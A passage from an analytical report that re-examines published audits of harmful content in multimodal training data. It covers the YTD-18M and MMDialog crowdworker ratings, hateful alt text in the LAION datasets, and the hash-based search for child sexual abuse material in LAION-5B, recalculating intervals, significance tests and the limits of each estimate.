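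The YTD-18M filter was therefore cautious about removing material. Han and colleagues don't explain how they chose the thresholds. The five decimal places suggest a calculation, perhaps one that found the score at which a chosen share of flags was correct on labelled transcripts. A classifier's scores are not necessarily probabilities, so a threshold of 0.99534 does not mean that a flag had to be at least 99.5% likely to be correct. The lower threshold for hate also need not mean stricter filtering, because scores for hate may have run lower than those for abuse. Repeating the filtering requires the same version of the Rewire models, because a retrained model can give the same text a different score.

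The texts may explain much of the difference from SODA. GPT-3.5 writes tidy sentences, and few of its conversations were likely to be offensive. Kim and colleagues removed only about 1% of them with Rewire at a threshold of 0.5. A separate safety classifier removed 4.3% because the situation seemed to need intervention, usually for a crime or an emergency. Unpunctuated speech transcripts with recognition errors are much harder for a text classifier, and the same threshold might have removed a lot of harmless material from YTD-18M.

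The filter scored only the words in the transcript, and the earlier thumbnail check looked for objects without assessing whether they were suitable. A bedroom scene from a film would pass if its dialogue was harmless. The filter also ran before the small model rewrote the transcripts, so neither the final dialogues nor their frames had a safety check until crowdworkers saw a sample.

### What the crowdworkers did

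Han and colleagues recruited the workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $15 an hour. Workers first had to pass a qualification task. Three workers rated each of the 1,000 dialogues, giving 1,500 judgments per corpus on any question that applied to every dialogue.

Most of the eight questions on the rating form concerned quality and the use of pictures. Workers judged whether a dialogue was sensible, meaning reasonable, logical and not confusing, and whether it was specific, meaning not dull or generic. They also recorded whether the people talking were visible in the pictures. If so, they noted facial expressions and posture; otherwise, they rated how closely the dialogue related to the pictures and how far it was grounded in them. For YTD-18M, they also judged whether the video's title fitted the conversation.

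The eighth question asked about explicit or offensive content. It was multiple choice, with an "Others" option that let workers add a comment. It covered the dialogue and its images together, so workers could catch hateful combinations of the two. But a worker who read a description of sex and one who saw a pornographic photograph would both have chosen the sexual option, so we can't tell from the answers whether the content was in the dialogue or the images.

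The published results have only three categories: sexually explicit, hate speech and others. Abuse without a hateful motive and graphic violence have no category of their own, and presumably went under "others" when workers reported them at all. Han and colleagues don't report what the comments said, so the audit can't show how much violence got into YTD-18M after they switched off that part of the filter.

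### Results and the explanation Han and colleagues give

| Unsafe content | YTD-18M | MMDialog |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Hate speech | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Others | 0.3% | 0.9% |

These must be percentages of judgments, because a percentage of 500 dialogues would be a multiple of 0.2%, and 0.5% is not. The workers chose the sexual category about three times as often for MMDialog as for YTD-18M, and hate speech about eight times as often. Sexual content was the most common problem in YTD-18M's YouTube dialogues, while hate speech was the most common in MMDialog's social-media threads, even though Feng and colleagues had already removed dialogues with explicit offensive words.

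Han and colleagues mark all three differences as statistically significant. They give the criterion as p < 0.5, presumably a typo for the 0.05 they use elsewhere. Statistical significance does not measure how uncertain such small shares are.

The other ratings show how the two corpora differ on qualities other than safety. Scores in the table range from 1 to 3, and the two scores about pictures cover only dialogues whose speakers were not visible.

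| Other ratings | YTD-18M | MMDialog |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers visible | 61.6% | 11.5% |
| Sensible | 2.495 | 2.479 |
| Specific | 2.650 | 2.464 |
| Related to the pictures | 2.589 | 2.580 |
| Grounded in the pictures | 2.429 | 2.463 |

The two corpora score nearly the same on most of these questions. YTD-18M did better on specificity, with 70.6% of ratings in the top category against 59.7% for MMDialog. Its average in the table is probably a little too high, since the published breakdown gives 2.625, but it would still be well ahead at that figure. Han and colleagues cite their corpus's higher scores for sense and specificity as an advantage, and suspect that social-media threads flow less naturally because people don't reply in direct succession.

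The two corpora differ by far the most in how often the speakers are visible. When Han and colleagues used CLIP to compare 1,000 random images from each corpus, they again found many more people speaking in YTD-18M. A typical YTD-18M frame shows someone talking to a camera or to another person, while MMDialog's pictures are whatever users wanted to post, such as a primrose in a ditch or an album cover. The workers therefore answered the safety question about quite different kinds of picture.

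Han and colleagues "suspect" that their safety filter accounts for the lower rates of sexual content and hate speech in YTD-18M. They didn't test this, which would have required rating a sample of segments from before the filter was applied. The explanation is most plausible for hate speech, because the Rewire models score that kind of language and the gap between the datasets is widest there. For sexual content, the filter could help only if the words indicated what the images showed. MMDialog also had a filter, though a crude one, and other differences between YouTube and the social network could have produced some or all of the gap.

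The harmful items that remain are also used differently in training. Han and colleagues used YTD-18M to train CHAMPAGNE, a model that receives a video's title, its frames and the conversation so far, and learns to produce the next turn. The model can therefore learn to imitate an insult in the corpus, but it receives explicit frames only as input. With MMDialog, pictures can also be outputs. Feng and colleagues built one system that writes a description of a picture and passes it to an image generator, which they had trained further on the corpus. Another system answers by picking a picture from a set of candidates in the corpus, so it could in principle send a user an explicit photograph unchanged.

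Neither team measured how often its models produced harmful replies. Han and colleagues had three workers judge CHAMPAGNE's replies on 100 examples from each of two tests, but the questions covered sense, specificity, use of the image and conversational style.

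## What the YTD-18M and MMDialog figures can support

Han and colleagues published one percentage for each corpus and category, without counts or margins of error. The counts, intervals, tests and totals below are this report's own calculations from those percentages, which allow counts and margins of error to be recovered only within limits. The results support the gap between the corpora well for hate speech, less well for sexual content, and hardly at all for "other" content.

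### From percentages back to answers

Each of the 500 dialogues received three judgments, so one judgment accounts for 0.067 percentage points. MMDialog's 2.5% for hate speech represents 37 or 38 judgments, because 36 would be 2.4% and 39 would be 2.6%. The paper doesn't report how many dialogues those judgments cover. It could be as few as 13, if the workers nearly always agreed, or as many as 38, if no two workers flagged the same dialogue.

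| Category and corpus | "Yes" judgments | Dialogues marked by at least one worker | Dialogues marked by at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit, YTD-18M | 7 or 8 | 3 to 8 | 0 to 4 |
| Sexually explicit, MMDialog | 24 | 8 to 24 | 0 to 12 |
| Hate speech, YTD-18M | 4 or 5 | 2 to 5 | 0 to 2 |
| Hate speech, MMDialog | 37 or 38 | 13 to 38 | 0 to 19 |
| Others, YTD-18M | 4 or 5 | 2 to 5 | 0 to 2 |
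| Others, MMDialog | 13 or 14 | 5 to 14 | 0 to 7 |

The share of the MMDialog sample in which at least one worker saw hate speech is therefore between 2.6% and 7.6%. Under majority vote, a common rule for settling disagreements, the share could be anywhere from zero to 3.8%. The published 2.5% is how often a randomly chosen worker marks a randomly chosen dialogue as hate speech. That is reasonable to report, but it is not the prevalence under either rule, and another audit that used majority votes could get a very different figure from the same answers.

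The YTD-18M rates depend on a few ticked boxes. If workers ticked the hate-speech box by mistake once in every 300 answers, mistakes alone would produce the published 0.3%. The YTD-18M sample may therefore have contained no hate speech at all. Such mistakes would presumably be about as common for MMDialog, so they can't explain its higher rate.

### Testing each gap twice

The more the workers agreed, the less information their 1,500 judgments provide. Clustered standard errors correct for this agreement. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to statistics for testing language models, describes them as a "sliding scale" between unrelated and identical answers.

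To find the audit's place on that scale, one would need the individual answers, which Han and colleagues did not publish. But it is easy to calculate both ends, treating the sample as 1,500 independent judgments or as 500 dialogues on which all three workers gave the same answer. These are the 95% Wilson intervals:

| Category and corpus | Published share | Independent judgments | Full agreement |
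|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit, YTD-18M | 0.5% | 0.25% to 1.00% | 0.16% to 1.60% |
| Sexually explicit, MMDialog | 1.6% | 1.08% to 2.37% | 0.81% to 3.13% |
| Hate speech, YTD-18M | 0.3% | 0.12% to 0.73% | 0.07% to 1.29% |
| Hate speech, MMDialog | 2.5% | 1.82% to 3.42% | 1.45% to 4.27% |
| Others, YTD-18M | 0.3% | 0.12% to 0.73% | 0.07% to 1.29% |
| Others, MMDialog | 0.9% | 0.53% to 1.52% | 0.37% to 2.18% |

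Overlapping intervals don't prove that a gap is due to chance, so each gap needs its own test. The usual one divides the difference between the two shares by its standard error:

$$z=\frac{\hat p_1-\hat p_2}{\sqrt{2\,\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}}$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average of the two shares and $n$ is the sample size for each corpus. For hate speech with full agreement, $z$ is 0.022 divided by 0.0074, or 2.96. If the two corpora had the same rate, samples of this size would differ by at least that much about three times in a thousand, which is the p-value of 0.003 in the next table.

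| Gap between the corpora | Size | p, independent judgments | p, full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 2.2 points | below 0.000001 | 0.003 |
| Sexually explicit | 1.1 points | 0.003 | 0.09 |
| Others | 0.6 points | 0.03 | 0.22 |

At the customary level of 0.05, only the hate-speech gap survives both tests. The other two survive only if the judgments are independent.

This test assumes that sample shares follow a bell curve, which is doubtful when a cell of the table may hold only two harmful dialogues. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) criticises the use of intervals based on that assumption for small samples. An exact calculation avoids the assumption. With full agreement, the hate-speech counts would be 12 or 13 dialogues from MMDialog and one or two from YTD-18M. If the corpora had equal rates, each of those dialogues would be as likely to come from one sample as from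 the other. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction, would then be about 1.3%, and for 13 to 1 it would be 0.2%, so the hate-speech gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

For sexual content, the split would be 8 to 2 or 8 to 3, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven 11% or 22% of the time, respectively. The gap in the "other" category is weak evidence of a difference even if the judgments are independent, because the exact p-value is between 0.03 and 0.10, depending on how the published percentages were rounded.

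The true level of agreement probably lies between the two extremes. If the workers had always agreed, every count of judgments would be a multiple of three. In the first table only the 24 is, so workers must have disagreed on at least one dialogue in each of the other five cells. Based on the effective sample size, the gap in sexual content stays significant as long as the correlation between judgments on the same dialogue is below about 0.64. For "others" the limit is about 0.09, which workers with even a loosely shared idea of what is offensive would probably exceed.

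The worst case is slightly worse than full agreement, because a worker who sees hate speech everywhere may rate dozens of dialogues, which would link answers about different dialogues. Han and colleagues don't report how many workers took part or how many dialogues each one rated, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The calculations also support reading the paper's "p < 0.5" as a typo for 0.05. If the 1,500 judgments are independent, the small difference in how well the dialogues were grounded in the pictures has a p-value of about 0.4, so it would have been marked significant at a threshold of 0.5. It is not marked, but the three safety gaps are, and all three have p-values below 0.05 under the same assumption. The team therefore seems to have treated the judgments as independent.

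The size of a statistically significant gap can still be very uncertain. The published hate-speech rate for MMDialog is about eight times the rate for YTD-18M, but the 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 3 to 22 if the judgments are independent and from 1.5 to 45 if they fully agree. Under full agreement, the team would have needed about 1,350 dialogues from each corpus for an 80% chance of confirming the gap in sexual content, and about 2,600 from each for the gap in the "other" category.

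### A lower share and a larger number

YTD-18M has a lower rate than MMDialog in every category, but it has nearly 17 times as many dialogues. Multiplying the rates by the number of dialogues therefore gives higher counts for YTD-18M.

| Category | YTD-18M (18 million dialogues) | MMDialog (1,079,117 dialogues) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 90,000 | 17,000 |
| Hate speech | 54,000 | 27,000 |
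| Others | 54,000 | 10,000 |

These counts are the numbers of dialogues that one typical worker would mark after reading the whole corpus, and they are as uncertain as the shares. If the workers' judgments agree fully, the number of sexually explicit dialogues could be anywhere from 28,000 to 288,000 in YTD-18M and from 9,000 to 34,000 in MMDialog. YTD-18M very probably has more of them, since the interval for the ratio of its count to MMDialog's runs from about 1.3 to 21. It is uncertain which corpus has more dialogues with hate speech, because the ratio is two to one but its interval includes one even if the judgments are independent.

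The share is the better guide to how much of a model's training consists of sexually explicit dialogues. They make up one in 200 examples for a model trained only on YTD-18M and about one in 60 for a model trained only on MMDialog. Someone who has to find and delete the material, or who worries about the people shown in it, needs the count. Models may also process the same dialogue more than once. Han and colleagues trained their models for three passes over YTD-18M, so at the published rate each model processed sexually explicit dialogues about 270,000 times.

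Drawing a smaller random sample lowers the count of harmful items but leaves their share unchanged. Han and colleagues also trained one of their models on a reduced version of YTD-18M with two million dialogues. If the reduction was random, that version has about 10,000 sexually explicit dialogues, fewer than MMDialog has. The model's accuracy on a test of recognising sentiment in video fell only from 83.9% to 83.2%. Its performance dropped more on conversations about pictures, where perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, rose from 21.6 to 28.3. Shrinking the corpus is therefore an inefficient way to remove harmful items, because it also removes eight in nine harmless ones.

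### Whether the filter caused the gap

Han and colleagues suspect that their safety filter explains the lower rates of sexual content and hate speech in YTD-18M, which is plausible. The filter used a commercial classifier built to detect hateful language, and the corpora differ most in hate speech. The smaller gap in sexual content also fits, since a filter that processes only transcripts should have more trouble with a category that often appears in pictures. Feng and colleagues removed dialogues with explicit offensive words from MMDialog, but a word list misses hatred expressed in ordinary vocabulary, which a trained classifier has some chance of catching.

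That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. The ratio between the corpora is about 8 for hate speech and 3 for sexual content, but both estimates are so uncertain that the two true ratios could be equal. The "other" category also has a ratio of 3, even though the team switched off the filter's labels for violence and profanity. The abuse label was still on and may explain some of that difference, and the rest may be chance.

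If the YouTube segments originally contained as much harmful material as the finished MMDialog, the filter would have had to remove about 88% of the hateful segments and 69% of the sexual ones. The first figure is the cut needed to bring hate speech from 2.5% down to 0.3%. That is a lot to expect of a filter with thresholds as high as 0.84 for hate and 0.996 for sexual content, working on unpunctuated transcripts with recognition errors. Sampling error weakens this objection, because if the true ratio for hate speech is only 1.5, the low end of its interval, removing about 35% would have been enough.

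The starting assumption is also doubtful, because YouTube and the social network may have differed before anyone filtered anything. YouTube bans pornography. MMDialog doesn't name its platform, so readers can't check its rules, but some large social networks, including Twitter at the time, allowed adult images. A difference in rules alone could produce a threefold difference in sexual content.

YouTube also censors its automatic captions, by default replacing "potentially inappropriate words" with a blank in square brackets, according to its help page *Use automatic captioning*. Channel owners can turn the setting off, and it doesn't affect the sound or captions that people have edited by hand. If this default applied to the transcripts Han and colleagues collected, many slurs were already missing when the safety filter ran. If a speaker said "get those [slur] out of here", the filter would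 receive the sentence with a blank in place of the slur and might pass it. The crowdworkers would then read a rude sentence with no visible target.

A model trained on the text can't learn a word that the captions mask, so masking makes the corpus cleaner in one respect. But that improvement would come from YouTube's captioning, not the team's filter. Masking might even have made the filter perform worse, since a slur is often the strongest clue that a sentence is hateful.

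Speech recognition can also introduce offensive words by mistranscribing harmless ones. *‘Beach’ to ‘Bitch’* (2022), which examined transcripts of YouTube Kids videos, calls this "inappropriate content hallucination." YouTube gives such mistakes as the reason for its masking. Masking lowers the measured rate of offensive language and these mistakes raise it, but nobody has published the size of either effect for YTD-18M.

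The small model that turned the filtered transcripts into dialogue may have learned from GPT-3 to clean up crude language as well as punctuation. If so, some of the crude language was removed after filtering. Comparing offensive words in the transcripts with those in the finished dialogues could test this, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

The choice of videos may also matter. Han and colleagues write that they followed earlier projects in filtering videos by metadata. One project of this kind, *MERLOT Reserve* (2022), found its channels through videos other than news and sport, and favoured channels where the speech related closely to the picture. A corpus drawn from a similar pool would contain many videos about cooking and repairs and few political arguments. Feng and colleagues instead chose popular hashtags and collected whatever replies the posts had received.

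The filter is a weaker explanation for the gap in sexual content than for the other gaps. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) found only a slight correlation between harmful images and harmful captions in the image collection LAION, where some captions describing sexual violence were paired with inoffensive images. Speech in a video may match its frames better than alt text matches a web image. Still, if the gap is in explicit frames, a filter that doesn't examine frames is unlikely to be the main cause.

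### How to find out

A direct test would compare segments from before and after the filter. Much of the work is done already, because the 500 rated YTD-18M dialogues are a random sample of what the filter kept. What remains is to count the segments it removed and have workers rate a random sample of them, after putting them through the same conversion into dialogue. If the filter removed a share $q$ of all segments, and harmful ones make up a share $a$ of the removed segments and $b$ of the kept ones, the prevalence before filtering was

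$$\pi_{\text{before}} = qa + (1-q)b$$

Suppose the filter removed 2% of segments and workers found hate speech in 60% of those. The published rate for the kept segments is 0.3%, so the prevalence before filtering would be 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 0.3%, or about 1.5%. The filter would then have lowered the rate by 1.2 percentage points, a little over half of the 2.2-point gap with MMDialog. The rest of the gap would have to come from the platforms, the captions or the choice of videos.

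A release of the segments marked unsafe could supply the missing sample, provided that it included all of them or a random selection, and that Han and colleagues also published the total number removed. A list of only the highest-scoring segments would make $a$ too high. The paper mentions no such release, and the video identifiers that were released can't be used to identify the unsafe segments reliably. One could cut the listed videos into segments again and look for those that are missing, but a segment may be missing because it was too short or too long rather than unsafe, and a video whose segments were all unsafe would not be on the list.

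The easiest test, which needs no new ratings, would be for the team to run the same filter, with the same thresholds, over the text of the 500 MMDialog dialogues that workers have already rated. Between 13 and 38 of these have at least one hate-speech mark. If the filter removed most of those marked dialogues, it would be strong enough to account for the gap. If it removed only a few, something else must have kept YTD-18M cleaner, unless the filter works much better on speech than on posts. The test would require the original version of the classifier or saved copies of its scores.

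To isolate the effect of caption masking, researchers would have to transcribe a sample of the videos again with speech recognition that leaves offensive words in. Workers could then rate both versions of each conversation. The pictures would be identical, so any difference in the ratings would come from the text.

### What other corpora report

Later dialogue corpora lack comparable published figures. *TikTalk* (2023) collected comments from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and cut a pool of 153,340 videos to 38,703, with 367,670 dialogues, mostly by requiring a minimum number of likes. It also reports removing "some unethical comments", but gives no definition or count. Annotators examined a sample of 2,472 responses under 300 videos and judged whether each could be understood without the picture, the sound, the earlier text or outside knowledge. None of these questions concerned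 harmful content, though the annotators had the videos and comments in front of them.

Shi and colleagues published more detail on filtering for KwaiChat (2025). Filtering with ChatGPT removed 352,692 dialogues in six categories: illegal content, harmful content, inappropriate content, false information, morality and ethics, and privacy. Hate speech is classed as harmful content and pornography as inappropriate content, but the paper gives only the total. Three experts then read 200 random dialogues from the finished corpus, but they scored only whether each was coherent, logical and grammatical, with an average of 0.90 out of 1. In their ethics statement, Shi and colleagues warn that toxic or biased material remains in the data, but they don't estimate how much.

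Two other collections of multimodal conversations follow the same practice. For *PanoSent* (2024), a dataset of social-media conversations for studying opinions, scripts searched the text for keywords and people reviewed the flagged conversations. People also checked the images, videos and sound, which was feasible because there were fewer of them. *MMRC* (2025) draws on 87,912 conversations that 354 users had with 20 multimodal models over eight months. It excludes any dialogue found to contain violent, offensive or sensitive content. Neither description of the cleaning gives the share removed for harmful content.

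Annotators were checking multimodal dialogues before the 2023 audit. For *MMChat* (2021), a corpus from the Chinese social network Weibo, they checked 100,000 randomly chosen dialogues, 200 times as many as workers rated from either corpus in 2023. They judged whether the images were suitable, whether the text was free of offensive content, and whether the text related closely to the images. About 19,900 dialogues passed. The 80% failure rate does not measure how common harmful content was, because a dialogue could also fail for showing a selfie, a screenshot of text or a picture that nobody mentioned.

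*MMChat* collected answers to the second question but reported only the dialogues that passed all three checks. Those answers alone would have given a human estimate of offensive text in a multimodal dialogue corpus. With 100,000 dialogues, a rate of 2.5% would have had a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points, compared with well over a point for MMDialog under full agreement. Like the YTD-18M figures, the estimate would have described a corpus that an automatic filter had already cleaned.

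Adding a harm question to the checks that these projects already ran would take little extra work, although small samples could rule out only relatively high rates of harmful content. If the three experts had found nothing harmful in their 200 KwaiChat dialogues, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate at 1.5%. That would distinguish the corpus from one with MMDialog's hate-speech rate, but not from one with YTD-18M's.

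## Automated searches of billions of image-text pairs, 2023 to 2024

Developers of dialogue models that handle images usually start with an image encoder already trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images. The encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. They connect it to a language model and train the combination on conversations. Researchers have trained some encoders on LAION's datasets, including those in OpenCLIP, an open counterpart to OpenAI's CLIP. The encoder inside a dialogue model may therefore have learned from pornographic or hateful web pages even if the developers checked every conversation in their own corpus.

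Auditors use software to search collections of this size. One search published in 2023 targeted hateful captions, which are fairly common but hard to define. Another published that year targeted images of child sexual abuse, which are extremely rare and illegal to possess in most countries.

### Hateful captions in two LAION datasets

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the 2.32 billion English image-text pairs in LAION-5B. They drew 100,000 random entries from each of LAION-400M's 32 files and each of LAION-2B-en's 128 files, which gave them 3.2 million and 12.8 million alt texts. They did not examine the images.

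They scored each alt text with pysentimiento, an open-source toolkit whose hate-speech model looks for misogyny and racism. The model gives three scores between 0 and 1: one for hateful content, one for whether the text targets particular people, and one for aggression. From these scores the team calculated what they call the Hate Content Rate. For a threshold $t$ it is

$$\text{HCR}(t) = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of alt texts that score above } t}{\text{number of alt texts scored}}$$

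Despite its name, this is a flag rate, not a prevalence. The main results use a threshold of 0.5.

| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| Alt texts scored | 3.2 million | 12.8 million |
| Hate Content Rate at 0.5 | 0.298% | 0.344% |
| 95% Wilson interval | 0.292% to 0.304% | 0.341% to 0.347% |
| Range across files | 0.26% to 0.33% | 0.297% to 0.382% |

The paper also mentions rates of 0.6% and 0.7%. Those are the highest points on curves that plot the rate against the threshold, so they correspond to thresholds below 0.5.

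The paper is slightly unclear about what its two main figures count. It describes them in one place as the share of texts with any of the three scores above 0.5, and in another as the share with a high hate score. These shares can't be exactly the same. An earlier version of the study, *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), lists a T-shirt slogan that scored 0.559 for being targeted but only 0.395 for hate. The figures probably describe the hate score alone.

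The reported rise of "nearly 12%" is a deliberately conservative estimate. It compares the lower end of the larger dataset's interval with the upper end of the smaller one's, which gives 12.26%. The central estimates differ by 15%, or 46 extra flags per 100,000 alt texts.

### Hateful text beside explicit images

LAION gave each image in LAION-2B-en an NSFW score from a classifier that processes only the image, and recommended 0.5 as the threshold for filtering. Birhane and colleagues checked whether images with high NSFW scores also had hateful alt texts. The correlation was 0.227 for the hate score, 0.215 for the targeted score and 0.076 for aggression, which they describe as slight.

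Of the images at or above the NSFW threshold, 6.25% had alt text that scored over 0.5 for hate, compared with 0.24% of the other images, a 26-fold difference. Correlations understate this connection because almost every image-text pair scores near zero for both NSFW content and hate.

Even so, most of the flagged texts accompany images that pass the NSFW filter. For the two rates to average 0.344%, about 1.7% of the images must be above the NSFW threshold. Those images then account for roughly three in ten of the flagged texts, so filtering the dataset by image alone would leave the other seven in ten.

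### Whether hate grows with scale

Birhane and colleagues conclude that making the dataset bigger made it more hateful, but size alone can't raise the rate of flagged content. A random sample of 400 million pairs from LAION-2B-en would have the same flag rate as the full dataset, apart from a tiny sampling error. The rate can only rise if the added material differs from the earlier material, so explaining the increase requires finding out what the collectors changed.

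LAION loosened at least one filtering rule between the two datasets. LAION-400M required a CLIP similarity of at least 0.3, while LAION-2B-en accepted 0.28. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible cause of the increase, and suggest that the larger collection may also have drawn more heavily on poor-quality parts of Common Crawl, the public web archive behind both datasets. The newly admitted pairs wouldn't need a much higher flag rate than the others to explain the increase. Suppose half of LAION-2B-en scored between 0.28 and 0.3, and the other half had LAION-400M's flag rate. A rate of 0.39% among the new pairs would then account for the entire increase.

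This would be easy to test, because the datasets list the similarity score of every pair. One could drop the pairs scoring below 0.3 from the sample of 12.8 million and recalculate the rate. If it fell to about 0.30%, the looser rule would be enough to explain the difference. If it stayed near 0.34%, the cause would have to be something else, such as the choice of web pages.

Pornography might also explain the gap. Alt texts from violent pornography scored above 0.9 for hate in the examples the team published, and the NSFW figures show that such material strongly affects the rate. If LAION-400M follows the same pattern as its successor, an increase in explicit images from 1.0% to 1.7% of the collection would produce the whole gap. Nobody can check this from the datasets' own labels, because LAION-400M has three-class NSFW tags instead of scores. Many people would reasonably call violent pornographic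 captions hateful towards women, but a scheme like the one the crowdworkers used for YTD-18M and MMDialog might class them as sexually explicit. The increase in hate would then be counted as an increase in pornography.

Birhane and colleagues calculated a separate rate for each of the 160 files and found a highly significant difference between the two groups. But the rates within each group vary about as much as they would by chance in random batches of 100,000. The files are therefore just random slices of each dataset, and the test only confirms a difference that the intervals had already established. It can't show that size caused the difference, because there are still only two datasets, and they differ in more than size.

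The study's results show that a confidence interval applies only to the dataset that was sampled, even if the same group built another dataset from the same archive. Applying the top of LAION-400M's interval to LAION-2B-en would predict at most 7.1 million flagged texts, but the larger dataset's own interval implies 7.9 to 8.1 million. (The paper gives 8.6 million as the upper figure, which doesn't match its interval.) MMDialog's hate-speech rate is likewise a poor guide to a new dialogue corpus from the same social network if the collectors choose different hashtags.

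### A tiny sampling error and an unknown classifier error

With 3.2 million texts, the margin of error for LAION-400M is 0.006 percentage points. For MMDialog, where people rated 500 dialogues, the interval for hate speech is up to 2.8 points wide. However, the LAION figures come from one program's assessments of short captions rather than human ratings, and the team published no error rates for that program on alt text.

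Some of the published scores are doubtful. A headline saying that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants and that tax rises would destroy American jobs scored 0.902 for hate. It is hostile to immigration, and some annotators might well label it hateful, but it contains no slur or call for violence and resembles much ordinary political news. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would still leave it flagged. A joking plea to burn a pair of trousers scored 0.517 for aggression.

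If pysentimiento wrongly flagged one harmless alt text in 1,000, a third of the flags in LAION-400M would be false. If it wrongly flagged three in 1,000, nearly all of the flags could be false. If it instead caught only half of the hateful texts and made no false flags, the true rate would be 0.6%. The Wilson interval does not account for these classification errors. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they knew of no research on how the tool's performance varies between topics or varieties of English, and they recommend repeating the study with other classifiers.

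The comparison between the datasets is more reliable than either rate if the classifier makes errors equally often on both. But the gap is only 0.046 percentage points. If LAION-2B-en contains more political headlines or rude T-shirt slogans, a slightly higher false-positive rate could explain the whole gap.

A small human check would have settled much of this. The samples contain about 9,500 flagged texts from LAION-400M and 44,000 from LAION-2B-en. Having people rate 500 randomly chosen flagged texts from each would give the classifier's precision on each dataset to within about 4.5 percentage points. Multiplying the flag rate by the precision gives the share of all texts that the classifier correctly flagged, and comparing the two shares would show whether the increase consists of real hate. Measuring how much hate the classifier missed would also require people to rate unflagged texts,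 and many more of them.

### Matching images against known abuse material

Researchers can search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by comparing images with those that child-protection organisations have already identified, without anyone having to look at them. Crowdworkers and ordinary classifiers are unsuitable because researchers can't lawfully download a sample and rate it.

The comparison uses hashes, short codes that a program computes from a file to identify it. Organisations such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection keep lists of hashes of known abuse images. A dataset builder computes the hash of each new image and checks whether that hash is on a list.

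Cryptographic hashes, such as MD5, match only exact copies of a file. Cropping a picture or saving it at a different quality changes the hash completely, so the match fails. Perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, are based on what a picture looks like, so similar pictures get similar hashes. The program reports a match if two hashes are close enough. This catches altered copies, but a loose threshold also produces false matches. Neither method can find an image that isn't on a list of known images, so the recall of a hash search depends on how complete the list is.

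### The Stanford search of LAION-5B

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) used both kinds of hash to search LAION-5B. The dataset holds about 5.85 billion image links with their alt texts, but no image files. Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse.

*Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), an interview, describes how the search worked. Thiel's team submitted web addresses to the PhotoDNA service, which fetched and checked the images. By default the service accepted about five requests a second. Checking the whole dataset at that speed would have taken 37 years, so the team began with the entries that LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe. They passed the matches to the Canadian centre, whose staff are allowed to look at such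 images and could remove false matches.

The team then checked images that resembled the confirmed ones. According to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, 27 initial matches in one part of the dataset led to 2,773 similar images, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of these (4.5%), but they included only 43 different pictures, some of which appeared up to eight times. The team also used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to look for abuse images that were not on any list, and compared NCMEC's exact hashes with those in LAION's records.

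The search covered more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). 404 Media reported that the search turned up 3,226 suspected cases, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them.

The team found about one suspected case per 1.8 million entries in the dataset and one validated case per 5.8 million. These are minimum rates, because the team checked only a small, targeted part of the dataset and about 30% of the links they tried were dead. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what they found. Scaling up from the 32 million entries would overestimate the rate, since the team had chosen them for being suspicious.

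A small random sample is very unlikely to include content this rare. If one image in 1.8 million is abusive, a sample of 500 has about one chance in 3,600 of including any. Finding none in a sample of 500 would rule out only rates above 0.6%, which in LAION-5B would be 35 million images. By the rule of three, an auditor would need a random sample of about 5.4 million images for a 95% chance of finding at least one suspected case, and several times more to estimate the rate with any accuracy.

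Targeted searching solves this problem, but it doesn't give an unbiased estimate of prevalence, because nobody knows what share of all cases the search reached. It can prove that the material is there and find many of the individual files, which is what matters most for removing them and for the children shown.

### Re-LAION-5B and the disputed upper bound

LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report, and took down LAION-400M as well. Re-releasing the dataset with only the illegal entries removed would have been risky, because many people had copies of the old version and could have compared the two to get a list of links to abuse images. Thiel had raised this problem in his interview with Hendrix.

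LAION published the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It removed 2,236 links that matched hashes from the Canadian centre, the UK's Internet Watch Foundation or Thiel. To hide which links had matched, it also removed tens of millions of other entries, mostly with high NSFW scores and suspicious words in the text. One version lacks about 65 million of the original entries, and a stricter version lacks about 176 million.

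The matching used hashes of the images that LAION had stored from early 2023, so it could identify images that had since disappeared from the web. These images matter for an audit of training data because a developer who downloaded the dataset's images in 2022 would have received them.

LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to suspected CSAM known to its partners, and says claims of many thousands are therefore false. It also argues that about 1,228 of these links were probably dead, since Thiel had validated only 1,008 live ones. But Thiel had checked only a small part of the dataset, so a link he didn't validate could have been live but outside his search. Whether a link still worked in 2024 also doesn't affect what earlier models were trained on.

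The dataset could have contained more such images than the 2,236 links suggest, because exact hashes miss altered copies and images not yet on a list. LAION's own figures suggest that this happened often. The two partner organisations supplied 16.2 million hashes, which produced at most 1,147 matches, while Thiel's 3,114 hashes produced 1,714. At least 1,089 of the links, nearly half, therefore matched only Thiel's hashes. Some of those may have been wrongly suspected, since experts had validated fewer than a third of his cases, but the partners' lists clearly didn't cover everything he had found.

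The overlap allows a rough estimate of what both searches missed. Ecologists count fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the two catches contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ fish, and $m$ are in both, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

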